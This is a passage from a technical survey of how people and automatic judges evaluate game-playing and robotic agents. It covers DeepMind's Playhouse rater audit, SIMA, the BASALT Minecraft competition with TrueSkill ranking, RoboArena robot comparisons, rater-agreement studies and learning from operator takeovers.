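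DeepMind first had these raters draw a curve showing how well the player was doing over time. This took too long, and the curves were inconsistent between raters and between types of task, so the team switched to a verdict of success or failure, with a mark for the moment of success. Raters saw solver episodes only from the instruction onwards and for at most 60 seconds. If the solver sent a message, the clip ended five seconds later, so only the first answer counted.

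People also attempted the suite's scenarios, and raters marked only about 73% of these attempts as successes. To find out why, the team reviewed 100 of the attempts that raters had marked as failures.

| Source of the failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater marked a success as a failure | 11 |
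| Rater was too strict | 15 |
| Answer or situation was ambiguous | 15 |

The last three rows make up 41 of the 100. Some raters failed players for typing an unnecessary message, or for building a row with a potted plant on its side. Ambiguous cases often involved shades of pink and off-white, or objects that a player had to search the room to count.

If all 41 had counted as successes, the human score would have risen from 73% to about 84%. Correcting only the 11 plain mistakes would have raised it to 76%. But the team reviewed only failures, so we don't know how many attempts raters wrongly marked as successes, and correcting those would lower the score.

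DeepMind's agents had roughly matched the average human score on this test by 2022. The audit also suggests that this average understates what people can do, because a quarter of the failures in the audit came from people who hadn't tried, and skilled players could get close to 100%.

### What the recordings leave out

After the takeover point, the setter in the suite stands still and says nothing, because the recorded actions would rarely make sense once the agent had done something different. This rules out real conversation, as training with replayed setters does. An agent that sensibly asks a question gets no answer and will probably run out of time. The agent also can't hand the setter an object.

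DeepMind suggests splitting a conversation into several scenarios, each testing the agent's next reply. The earlier replies would then come from a person, so the test would not show how an agent deals with having confused the setter in its own first message. Another suggestion is to have a trained agent play the setter.

For simpler tasks, the lack of a live setter seems to matter little. In 2020 the team tested the same agent with replayed setters and with live ones, then had raters judge both from recordings. The agent succeeded 57.02% of the time with replayed setters and 59.01% with live ones. The difference may come from live setters moving out of the agent's way. But the team had excluded two kinds of request from the replayed test because they needed the setter's cooperation, so the results don't show how much the lack of a live setter matters for such tasks. The test also didn't compare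 live verdicts with recorded ones, which would require setters to score their own episodes and other people to judge recordings of them.

A passive recording may also never contain the behaviour a developer wants to judge. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, using characters in a simulated family. They wanted to know, for example, how a character handles conflict, but conflict rarely arose by itself. They compared language models that read logs of the simulation with one that joined it as a family member and provoked the relevant situations.

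The participating judge gathered enough evidence for a verdict in 92% of cases, compared with 54% and 56% for the two judges that only read logs. It matched human labels 70% of the time, while the log readers matched them 40% and 33% of the time. Most of its lead over the better log reader seems to come from having enough evidence more often, because the published totals suggest that the two were right about equally often when they reached a verdict. All three judges were language models, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge by participating or by reading logs. DeepMind's suite partly avoids the lack of evidence by choosing its scenarios in advance, but it can't follow up on what the agent does.

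The suite also depends on restoring a world to exactly the same state. This took considerable engineering even in the Playhouse, and the team thinks it is likely to be intractable outside simulation. Robot developers can still record live trials for other people to judge later, which keeps some of the convenience of recordings. But the trials would no longer start from identical situations, which are the main protection against one robot getting an easier test.

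### Human judges in commercial games

DeepMind's later agents moved from the Playhouse to commercial video games, whose internal state other programs can rarely read. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows typed instructions using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. Where on-screen text confirmed success, a program could score the attempt. Otherwise, people who had each played the game for at least 16 hours judged recordings, usually with five people rating each video.

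The judges failed any attempt in which the agent first did something irrelevant, even if it then completed the task. Under this strict standard, human players succeeded only 60% of the time in one comparison. The rule makes it harder for an agent to succeed by trying everything, but it also means that an agent fails if it starts on the wrong thing and then corrects itself. Scores from different projects are hard to compare unless their judges treat such corrections the same way.

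*SIMA 2* (2025) kept the five independent ratings per video for tasks that a program could not score, across six games. If each rater were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of five would be right 99% of the time. That figure is probably too optimistic, because many of the mistakes found in the Playhouse audit came from ambiguous tasks, and five people can easily misjudge an ambiguous task in the same way.

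People experienced in each game attempted the tasks under the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds. They often ran out of time because of inattention, network delays or clumsy controls, so DeepMind also reports their success without the limits. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to the timed human score on both human-judged and automatically scored tasks. DeepMind warns against reading too much into the comparison, since people tended to fail because they ran out of time, and agents because they explored badly.

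The project also had people compare two recordings of the same task side by side, which the Playhouse team had considered impractical for open-ended sessions. Such comparisons are much easier when both attempts follow one instruction from a defined starting point. DeepMind used a small set of them to adjust the instructions for an automatic judge. This judge is a Gemini model that scores each video from 0 to 100 and counts 50 or more as a success. Its scores then helped SIMA 2 learn in a game it had not trained on. An earlier automatic judge, trained on human verdicts in 2020, had reached 82% balanced accuracy on human attempts but only 62% on attempts by the team's best agent.

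Some newer game benchmarks avoid human verdicts on individual attempts. *GameWorld* (2026) measures progress from the state of the game. In *Game2Player* (2026), programs score the attempts, and people checked that the success conditions for all 287 tasks matched the stated goals. Automated scoring takes less human work when many agents take the same test, and it avoids the inconsistency of judges who get tired or become stricter. But it works only if someone can write the success condition. That would be hard for "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", one of DeepMind's example instructions for SIMA, because a game wouldn't normally record whether a pile of rocks marks anything.

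## Ranking Minecraft agents on tasks without a score

In 2021 and 2022, the BASALT competition invited researchers to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. The game couldn't record whether an agent had done what people wanted, so the organisers paid people to compare videos of the agents. They then used a rating system from online gaming to turn thousands of comparisons into a ranking.

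### The four tasks

The agents saw only the screen and acted through a simulated keyboard and mouse.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down to it, and stop inside | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then stop while facing it from a good angle, which counts as photographing it | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
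| House | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then turn around to show it | 12 minutes |

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), Shah, Wild and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected a reward formula to be hard to write. A program with access to the game's data could count the animals inside a fence, but a rule for a beautiful waterfall is much harder to write, as is a list of what a new house must share with its neighbours to match their style.

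They also wanted a world that gave no clues to the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to play properly soon dies, so even an agent driven only by curiosity can get a high score. A Minecraft agent can wander around a village without building anything, and the game continues.

### What the judges saw and answered

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published the judgements from the 2022 competition. Each judge read the task description and watched two videos side by side. Both agents had started at the same place in the same world, so neither had a nearer cave or a flatter building site. The judge then filled in a form with four parts:

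1. **Factual questions about each agent.** For the waterfall, these were whether it had created one and whether the video ended with the agent looking at it.
2. **Comparative questions.** These included which agent chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. Judges could answer left, right, draw or not applicable.
3. **An overall choice** of left, right or draw.
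4. **A written reason** of at least 100 characters.

The animal pen task had the most factual questions, six, while the house task had one factual question and seven comparative ones. The 3,049 comparisons produced 27,905 answers, including the overall choices, or about nine per comparison.

The instructions told judges that the specific questions might help them choose the overall winner. This probably led judges to consider the same things, but it may also have led them to give the listed details more weight than they otherwise would. *BEDD* does not report testing the form without these questions.

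The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They needed an acceptance rate of at least 99% on at least 10,000 earlier tasks, and had to pass a quiz on Minecraft. The organisers still rejected 417 answers, about 12%, for problems such as duplicate or irrelevant reasons. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports that the written reasons helped substantially in finding poor answers. Without them, many of these answers would have been accepted, because a click doesn't show whether the judge was careful.

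### How TrueSkill ranks the agents

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, developed the rating system to match players of similar ability on Microsoft's Xbox Live. It describes an agent's skill by a mean, which is the best estimate, and a standard deviation, which shows how uncertain that estimate is. In each match, the agent's performance p varies randomly around its skill:

- A wins if p_A − p_B > ε.
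- The match is a draw if the two performances differ by no more than ε.

The margin ε depends on how common draws are. As in the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap in skill makes a win more likely, but TrueSkill calculates the probability with a bell curve and also tracks uncertainty.

On Xbox Live, each player's skill rating starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If one newcomer beats another in a game without draws, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. If a newcomer beats an established player with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1, the newcomer's mean rises to 32.7 but the established player's falls only to 29.9, because the newcomer's rating was much less certain.

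Matches between similar players are the most informative, since an expert's win over an agent that presses keys at random adds little information. The BASALT website therefore chose the pairs that would reduce uncertainty the most. The share of pairs that judges called a draw ranged from 28% for caves to 44% for animal pens, but random pairing would probably have produced fewer draws.

The organisers calculated separate ratings for each task, rescaled them so that 0 was average, and took the mean over the four tasks. These are some of the 2022 results:

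| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

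The judges clearly separated people from agents and put the random agent last on every task. Smaller differences are less reliable. In 2021 the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) accept in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that a second evaluation might have ranked them differently. That year's public leaderboard, which relied on too few comparisons, had a completely different order from the final one.

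A rating also depends on who else takes part, so scores from different years aren't comparable. Nor does a high score mean an agent can do the task. In one waterfall comparison, the judge preferred an agent that hadn't finished because the other couldn't climb the mountain. Ranking failed attempts helps measure early progress, but a developer deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know how often it succeeds.

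### Comparisons as a way of training

BASALT let teams train their agents however they liked, and the winners made little use of human comparisons. GoUp, for example, combined networks that recognised caves, animals and flat ground with hand-written scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. KAIROS did train its 2022 agent on people's choices between videos, and scored −0.36, slightly below the imitation baseline.

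Another team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model in 2021 that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left the model out of its entry. The team had been short of time and had used a program to supply the preferences. The program always marked human play as better than the agent's, and later clips as better than earlier ones. A model can learn to recognise such differences without learning what makes a good animal pen, so high accuracy on pairs of clips is weak evidence that a reward model will be useful for training. These attempts don't rule out teaching the tasks with human comparisons, since the teams had little time and other parts of their systems may have failed.

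### What a comparison costs

The 3,049 comparisons took 65 judges about 273 hours and cost $14,849, or 5.4 minutes and $4.87 each. An appendix to *BEDD* gives the average time as 5.12 minutes. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid judges $3.75 for it. The rest of the cost presumably came from rejected answers, bonuses and fees.

Each comparison took 5.4 minutes, longer than the 1.92 minutes lawyers needed for legal documents but less than the seven minutes people needed for long chatbot replies. Ten hours would yield about 112 comparisons. But each comparison came with about eight other answers, so each answer took only 35 seconds and cost only 53 cents. If a developer needs the details, a long form is a much better use of the time spent watching.

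Judges took 6.3 minutes on average to compare two videos of the house-building task, including the time spent answering questions and writing a reason. When the agents used their full 12 minutes, a typical judge must have skipped or sped up parts of the videos, even if both played at once. *BEDD* doesn't report how much of each video people watched, or whether those who watched more gave different verdicts.

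The evaluation covered 17 players, including the two experts and the random agent, which works out to about 16 hours and $873 per player. The Playhouse suite took up to 30 hours per agent, but covered 160 situations instead of four tasks.

### What the separate questions revealed

The detailed answers showed strengths and weaknesses that the overall ranking did not. GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human experts, but did much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. A program that only checked for flowing water would not have detected these weaknesses. In the cave task, the same agent was reasonably good at searching and reaching promising areas but struggled to find caves. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was at fault, which gives developers a specific component to fix.

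The answers also need to be read together. An agent that presses random keys rarely damages a village, so it should do well on the question about harm and badly on almost everything else. Milani and colleagues recommend using this pattern to check that judges are answering sensibly. "Caused no harm" would be a poor reward by itself, because an agent could earn it by standing still.

Even when judges answer separate questions about each agent, they can disagree about how much each answer should count. One judge preferred an agent because it had built a house, although it had used the wrong blocks. A judge who cared more about the village's appearance might have chosen the other agent. Asking about blocks and houses separately can at least show where two such judges differ.

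### Whether judges agreed

Neither *BEDD* nor the report on the 2022 competition gives an agreement figure for BASALT, but the dataset may contain repeated judgements of the same pair of videos. If each of the 17 players had one video for each of ten starting worlds, there would be 1,360 possible same-world pairs per task. Each task had 682 to 914 comparisons, with a preference for close matches, so some pairs probably came up more than once. The published answers identify the videos, so researchers could look for these repeats and calculate agreement.

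*PlaySuite* (2026), a more recent benchmark, measured agreement on a simpler kind of judgement. Six people independently rated an agent's progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624, and two people's ratings were at most one level apart 93.0% of the time, though ratings picked at random from five equally common levels would be that close 52% of the time. These people rated progress in single videos, so their agreement could differ a lot from that of people choosing the better of two waterfalls.

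### Which agent seems more human

BASALT judges also said which player seemed more human-like, which matters to game developers who want believable characters. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) studied this question on its own in *Navigates Like Me*, using short videos of a character running to a target in a commercial game. Each judge saw six pairs of videos, with a person controlling the character in one and an agent in the other, and had to pick the one that "navigates more like a human would in the real world".

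Against two standard agents, the median judge correctly identified the person in five out of six pairs. The team then built a third agent with finer control over turning, and penalised it for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly. Against this agent, the median judge was right in three out of six pairs, the score expected from guessing. All three agents reached the target in about the same time, so the difference came from how they moved. But everyone in each study saw the same six pairs, so the result is stronger evidence about those videos than about the agent in general.

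Two judges who are each right five times out of six, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree 72% of the time. That is about the same as the agreement rate for text answers, even though this question has a correct answer.

Judges' confidence didn't track their accuracy. They were about equally sure of their answers for one of the standard agents and for the new one, although they recognised the person far more often when the comparison was with the standard agent. Experience with games didn't predict accuracy either. The team suspects this is because everybody knows what walking looks like, and that experience would matter in a full game.

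People also understood the question in different ways. One judge thought a video looked less human because the character jumped from a height that would injure a real person. Another thought bumping into a wall looked human because distracted players do that. Of the 53 written reasons the team checked, 11 were about how people play games, 2 were about how people move in real life, and 40 were unclear. The team had asked about real life, but an earlier survey question about gaming experience may have misled people. The BASALT form asked which player seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player", which refers more clearly to how people play games.

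People can rank agents fairly consistently by how human-like they seem. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), people compared videos of humans and several agents. The humans won 74% of their comparisons, the best agent 71% and the worst 14%. A separate test, in which people had to tell humans from agents, gave nearly the same order.

Automating these judgements is harder when the differences are small. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell whether a person or an agent had produced a recording. The best networks did this well but couldn't reproduce the finer distinctions that human judges made between agents.

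### Judging Minecraft agents since 2022

The 2022 ranking is now a historical record, and much of the later work on Minecraft agents measures how often they complete defined tasks. *OpenHA* (2025) uses more than 800 manually designed and checked tasks covering movement, menus and combat. Each evaluation uses a new world and starting point, which tests whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar places. BASALT's shared starting worlds made pairs fairer to compare but covered far fewer situations.

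Other tests separate the skills an agent needs. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) tests agents first on simple instructions, then on finding the right visible object, such as "the sheep on the right", and finally on finding objects that are out of sight. A success rate on such tasks is easier to interpret than a TrueSkill rating because it doesn't depend on how other agents perform.

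Researchers are also replacing human judges with automatic ones for open-ended tasks. *MineExplorer* (2026) lists MCU, a Minecraft benchmark with automatic evaluation, among the current options. *OpenHA* criticises MCU for relying on tasks written by language models, because such tasks may not give a fair or stable success rate.

*PlaySuite* tested its automatic judge, a model that watches gameplay videos, against the six human raters. The judge's rating was within one progress level of a human's 90.4% of the time, nearly as often as the humans' ratings were of each other's, and adding it as a seventh rater lowered alpha only from 0.624 to 0.605. A larger model from the same family came within one level 91.6% of the time, but two other models did so only 81.2% and 77.3% of the time. The test covered progress and specific milestones, so even the best model's result doesn't show that it could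 tell whether a new house suits its village.

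## Comparing two robots on the same task

The BASALT organisers could start two Minecraft agents in the same place in identical worlds. Someone testing a real robot has to put objects such as a cup or towel back by hand, and a tester in another laboratory will have different lighting and a different table and cup. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, asked each tester to set up the same scene twice, once for each of two policies. They used hundreds of these pairs to rank all the policies, without trying to make the laboratories match.

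### A RoboArena session

Evaluators at seven universities took part. They all used the same type of robot, an arm with a two-fingered gripper and cameras on its wrist and beside it. The evaluator is both the operator and the rater. Each session has four steps:

1. A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator sees only network addresses, so doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges some objects and types an instruction, such as putting a blue cup into a yellow bowl.
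3. The arm runs the first policy until it finishes or runs out of time. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and the arm runs the second policy.
4. The evaluator gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and writes down the reason.

The progress score reflects the furthest point the robot reached, so a robot that puts a cup in the right place and then picks it up again keeps its credit. When evaluators choose which robot did better, they decide for themselves what "better" means.

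In the Playhouse, people gave easier requests to weaker agents. That can't distort a RoboArena comparison, because the evaluator sets one task for both policies before seeing either act. The blinding is less secure, because an evaluator who has worked on a policy might recognise how it moves. Atreya and colleagues haven't tested what happens when evaluators answer at random or deliberately mislead.

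### How the rankings compared with a fixed test

The project collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting rankings, evaluators also ran and scored the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The average progress scores from these runs gave a reference ranking.

Atreya and colleagues compared RoboArena with an existing test that runs every policy 44 times across the same 17 tasks. RoboArena's rankings matched the reference much better. They became accurate within about 100 comparisons, or 200 runs, while the fixed test needs 308 runs for seven policies.

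The reference favours RoboArena, though. It covers exactly the tasks that RoboArena's evaluators chose, and 1,224 of its 4,284 runs are the same runs they compared. The fixed test could have measured its own 17 tasks perfectly and still produced different results from the reference. Still, the result shows that 17 tasks are a poor substitute for hundreds when the goal is to measure general ability. A developer who needs a robot for one job should test it on that job. Fixed tests are also better for measuring the effect of a single change, such as moving a camera, because RoboArena's scenes differ in many ways at once.

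### Why task difficulty affects the ranking

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each policy a single skill value, θ, and assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. In RoboArena, though, one pair of policies might have to pick up a cup while another has to fold a towel.

The team's task-aware model sorts comparisons into types of task, t, and calculates the chance that A wins as

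P(A wins) = Σ_t ν_t · σ(θ_A + ψ_{A,t} − τ_t) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_{B,t} − τ_t)]

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons of type t, and τ_t is the difficulty of that type. The offset ψ_{A,t} is how much better or worse A does on that type than expected from its overall skill. The first σ term is the chance that A succeeds, and the term in square brackets is the chance that B fails.

Suppose A has a skill of 1, B has a skill of 0, and neither has any particular strengths. The ordinary model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. The table shows what the task-aware model predicts at three levels of difficulty. The last column assumes that evaluators choose at random when both policies succeed or both fail.

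| Task | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both or neither | A preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (τ = −3) | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Medium (τ = 0.5) | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% | 62.2% |
| Hard (τ = 4) | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 51.5% |

When exactly one policy succeeds, it is policy A 73% of the time at every difficulty. But this rarely happens on easy and hard tasks, so most choices there give no information about skill. The true skill gap is 1, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate it at about 0.06 if trained only on the easy tasks, and at 0.5 if trained only on the medium tasks.

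Because the server assigns policies at random, no pair of policies should consistently get easier tasks. Differences in difficulty therefore add noise to the ranking more than they favour any one policy. The noise still matters because 612 comparisons over 21 possible pairs of policies average only about 29 per pair.

The offsets address a separate problem, that policies have different strengths. According to a language model's summary of the comparisons, the strongest policy, π0-FAST-DROID, usually won or tied on tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, but lost or tied most tasks that involved wiping, stirring or other tool use. Its record against a policy that is good with tools would depend heavily on which tasks the evaluators chose.

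Nobody labels the task types, so the program estimates how likely each comparison is to belong to each type, adjusts the skills, difficulties and offsets to fit, and repeats. Its ranking was closer to the reference than those from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and from Elo, the rating system used in chess. But the default setting has 60 types, so the program has to estimate more than 500 numbers from 612 comparisons. Although a penalty discourages large skills and offsets, the types are unlikely to correspond to real categories such as folding or stacking.

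The formula also assumes that a policy wins by succeeding where the other fails, but the evaluators' written reasons show that they often judged on other grounds.

### Equal progress, but a clear preference

In 11% of the comparisons, or about 67, the preference didn't match the progress scores. The evaluator either gave both policies the same score but preferred one, or preferred the one with the lower score.

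Evaluators sometimes preferred a policy for its speed or confidence. In one session, both policies completed the task, but one moved sluggishly. In another, both almost finished, and the evaluator chose the more decisive one because the other had "solved the task by chance after multiple attempts". In a third, both closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight for it while the other got distracted by some plastic food.

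These preferences are useful in different ways. A robot that succeeds by luck may well fail next time, so preferring a decisive one is partly a prediction about reliability. A slow robot may be just as reliable but take longer. Sometimes the preference reflects progress that the score didn't include. For example, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver, but one put it near a banana, while the other wasn't close to either object.

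Some preferences also depended on the evaluator's idea of good behaviour. When two policies each took an object out of a bowl, the evaluator preferred the one that set it down beside the bowl, as "the more natural thing to do". The instruction hadn't asked for that, and another evaluator might not have cared.

Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ranking, which makes sense because, as in BASALT, the preferred robot may still have failed. But they don't say how many of the 11% had equal scores and how many had a preference that went against the scores. Preferences that went against the scores would matter more, because they would mean that evaluators sometimes care more about how a robot acts than about how far it gets.

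The other 89% does not measure agreement between people, because one evaluator gave both answers in the same session and probably tried to make them consistent. Testing whether different people would prefer the same robot requires several evaluators to judge the same runs.

### What people were asked in three robot-video studies

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had the same three annotators judge two sets of 200 video pairs. One set came from LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark, and the other from a simulated copy of seven tabletop tasks that the team had also given to a real robot. Both videos in a pair showed the same task with the same starting positions.

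The annotators had to choose the better robot based on smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, and could not call a tie. The team told them to favour steady movement over jerky or hesitant movement. It took these instructions almost word for word from the prompt for its automatic judges, including a warning not to hallucinate.

All three annotators agreed on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the other pairs. Two randomly chosen annotators therefore agreed about 86% and 87% of the time, compared with 72% to 73% in the older studies of text answers.

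In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the much narrower question of whether a robot had steered the tip of an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera at the end, through a small opening in a silicone model or from one end of a pig's windpipe to the other. The operator recorded success or failure live, and other people judged it from the endoscope's video. They agreed on all 546 attempts.

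In the second set of windpipe trials, for example, the operator's record and three video reviewers agreed on all 147 attempts. Of those attempts, 76 succeeded, so a lopsided mix of outcomes doesn't explain the agreement.

The reviewers also timed the successful windpipe trials. The team measured the reviewers' consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation comes from differences between attempts rather than from the reviewers. It was 0.994 in the first set of trials and 0.956 in the second.

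Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, studied robot videos generated by world models, which are networks that predict what will happen if a robot carries out a given series of actions. Eleven raters gave 544 ratings of 100 clips, with five or six ratings per clip. They rated 40 clips from 1 to 5 for how well the movement matched the commanded actions, and gave each of the other 60 a pass or fail on one of four visual qualities.

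The table lists the results of all three studies in order of agreement beyond chance. The *R2S-Eval* values are calculated from the unanimous votes, assuming that people chose the first and second video about equally often.

| Question | Answer | Items | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the endoscope get through? | Success or failure | 546 | 1.00 |
| Is the robot's arm intact? | Pass or fail | 15 | 0.888 |
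| Is the image quality acceptable? | Pass or fail | 15 | 0.815 |
| Which robot performed better? | First or second | 200 and 200 | About 0.71 and 0.73 |
| Is the gripper visible? | Pass or fail | 15 | 0.651 |
| Is the motion smooth? | Pass or fail | 15 | 0.605 |
| Does the movement match the commands? | 1 to 5 | 40 | 0.594 |

### Is agreement higher when the answer is easier to check?

Agreement may differ between the top and bottom of the table because some questions leave more to the rater's judgment. An endoscope's video shows whether the tip got through, but people judging "smooth" or "matches the commands" have to decide how much jerkiness or error to accept. But the studies also differ in how they measured agreement, who the raters were and which videos they watched.

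Some of the apparent gap between the 80% rate of unanimous votes and the alpha of 0.594 comes from the different measures, since the 80% rate is equivalent to an alpha of about 0.73. The comparison still isn't exact, because a five-point scale gives people more ways to differ, and the version of alpha used for it counts small differences less than large ones. The 0.594 is close to the alpha of 0.624 for the five-level progress ratings in *PlaySuite*.

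Agreement also depends on which videos are compared. In a third of the *R2S-Eval* pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, which should make the choice easy. These easy pairs can't account for all of the agreement, though. Even if the annotators were unanimous on all 67 of them in each set, they would still have been unanimous on 90 of the remaining 133 LIBERO pairs and 93 of the remaining 133 in the other set. Two annotators would then agree on the remaining pairs about 78% of the time for LIBERO and 80% for the other set.

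However, two robots that both fail can still be easy to tell apart. On the real robot, three of the six policies succeeded in more than half of their attempts and the other three in less than 8%. In some failures, the robot barely moved. A robot that reaches into a box and drops the block is clearly better than one that trembles in front of the box. Agreement would probably be lower for two versions of the same good policy.

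The effect of the raters' knowledge is harder to separate from the effect of the question they were asked. In the endoscope study, one of the people judging each attempt had operated the robot and watched it live, and the criterion left little room for interpretation. The annotators in *R2S-Eval* had a list of criteria but had to decide how to weigh them. Wang and colleagues don't describe those annotators' experience with robots, nor do Chen and colleagues describe their raters' experience, so expertise could explain some of the gap between these studies and the endoscope study.

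Comparing questions within one study removes many of these differences. The four pass-or-fail questions about generated clips used the same type of answer and the same pool of raters. Raters agreed less about gripper visibility (alpha 0.651) than about image quality (alpha 0.815), even though image quality sounds more like a matter of taste. This suggests that agreement depends on more than how easy a question is to check.

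This is weak evidence against the explanation, because each question covered only 15 clips. If five raters split three to two on one clip instead of all agreeing, alpha falls by roughly 0.1. Two such clips would account for the gap between gripper visibility and image quality. It may also be unclear whether a gripper counts as "visible" when it is half out of the picture or appears for only part of the clip.

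Even when a question has an objective answer that a computer can measure, the answer may not be easy for people to judge by eye. Chen and colleagues calculated how far the movement in each generated clip was from the correct movement. This error had a rank correlation of −0.826 with the raters' median score for movement, so clips with larger errors usually got lower scores. The raters could partly see the error, but they still differed in the scores they gave.

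In the endoscope study, operators recorded each attempt as a success, an ordinary failure or an emergency stop. Reviewers couldn't tell from the video whether someone had pressed the emergency stop, so the team counted emergency stops as failures when calculating agreement. It also left out 16 attempts by an early policy, all of which had ended in emergency stops. The reviewers therefore agreed perfectly about whether the endoscope arrived, but their agreement doesn't measure whether the robot behaved dangerously.

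The evidence fits the idea that people agree more when the deciding fact is visible on screen and the question defines what counts. The Playhouse audit fits it too, since some of its disputes were about whether a row still counts as a row when a plant is lying on its side. But no study has tested this by asking the same people both kinds of question, with and without a definition of what counts, about the same robot videos. RoboArena would suit such a test because it stores a recording, a progress score and a preference for every comparison. A second group of evaluators could answer the same questions from the recordings, which would show whether people agree more about progress than about which robot they prefer.

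### Getting careful answers from raters

Evaluators who operate the robot themselves have to pay attention to it, whereas people who only watch videos can click through without looking. The BASALT organisers dealt with this by quizzing judges on Minecraft and rejecting poor written reasons.

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite its name, also required written reasons. The researchers turned videos of real robots into simulated scenes and ran six policies in them, starting both runs in each comparison from identical conditions. Online workers compared the recordings without knowing which policies they were watching, and gave more than 8,500 preferences. The researchers found that people answered more accurately when they had to explain their answers, so written reasons can improve answers as well as help organisers find bad ones.

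Another option is to have raters describe each video before they choose. The automatic judges in *R2S-Eval* do this with a model that describes each video's smoothness, continuity, task success and use of force, then compares the two descriptions. Across eight models, the judges' choices matched the human majority on 82.9% of the LIBERO pairs and 91.9% of the others. Writing descriptions first would make it harder for people to overlook one of the criteria, but it would take longer. Anything missing from the descriptions can't affect the automatic judges' choices, a problem people could avoid by watching the videos again.

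The order of the videos can also affect judgments. When *R2S-Eval* swapped the two descriptions, the automatic judges kept their choice in 91.5% of cases, but they slightly favoured the first video when the two robots were almost equally good. *R2S-Eval* randomised the order for both the models and the human annotators, so a tendency to choose the first video would not consistently help one policy.

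Studies also differ in how they handle raters who have no preference. *R2S-Eval* forced a choice, so some of its disagreements may be guesses about robots that looked equally good. *RobotArena ∞* let people call a tie but left ties out of its ranking, which can make two policies look further apart than they are. If policy A wins 60 comparisons and policy B wins 40, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives A a 60% chance of winning. If A wins 6, B wins 4 and the other 90 are ties, the model still gives A 60%. The second estimate is less certain because it uses only ten results, but a developer would also need to know the share of ties to see how similar the two policies are.

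## Taking over when a robot goes wrong

RoboArena's evaluators let each robot carry on until it finished or ran out of time, even when it was clearly failing. Someone training a robot can instead take the controls, fix the problem and hand control back, as the Playhouse co-pilots did. Roboticists call this an intervention. It includes a demonstration of what the robot should have done, unlike a choice between two clips or a press of a "bad" key. It may also take little extra time if an operator already has to watch the robot to keep it from breaking things.

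### What a takeover reveals

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a spoon and its gripper drifts towards a cup. The operator takes over and steers around the cup. The takeover gives a training program evidence that something was going wrong, that the problem probably started shortly before the operator stepped in, and that the operator's path was better than letting the robot carry on.

The program can't determine why the operator stepped in. The cup may have been in danger, or the arm may have been moving too fast for the operator's liking. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), operators therefore describe each correction in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model then proposes rules to explain the corrections, and the program keeps those that fit all the corrections of the same type. With only five to eight corrections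 per task, real robots using this method made 61.0% of the possible progress, compared with 35.1% using the next-best method.

The program also never receives data on whether the takeover was necessary, because the takeover stopped the robot before it finished. The gripper might have stopped a centimetre short of the cup on its own.

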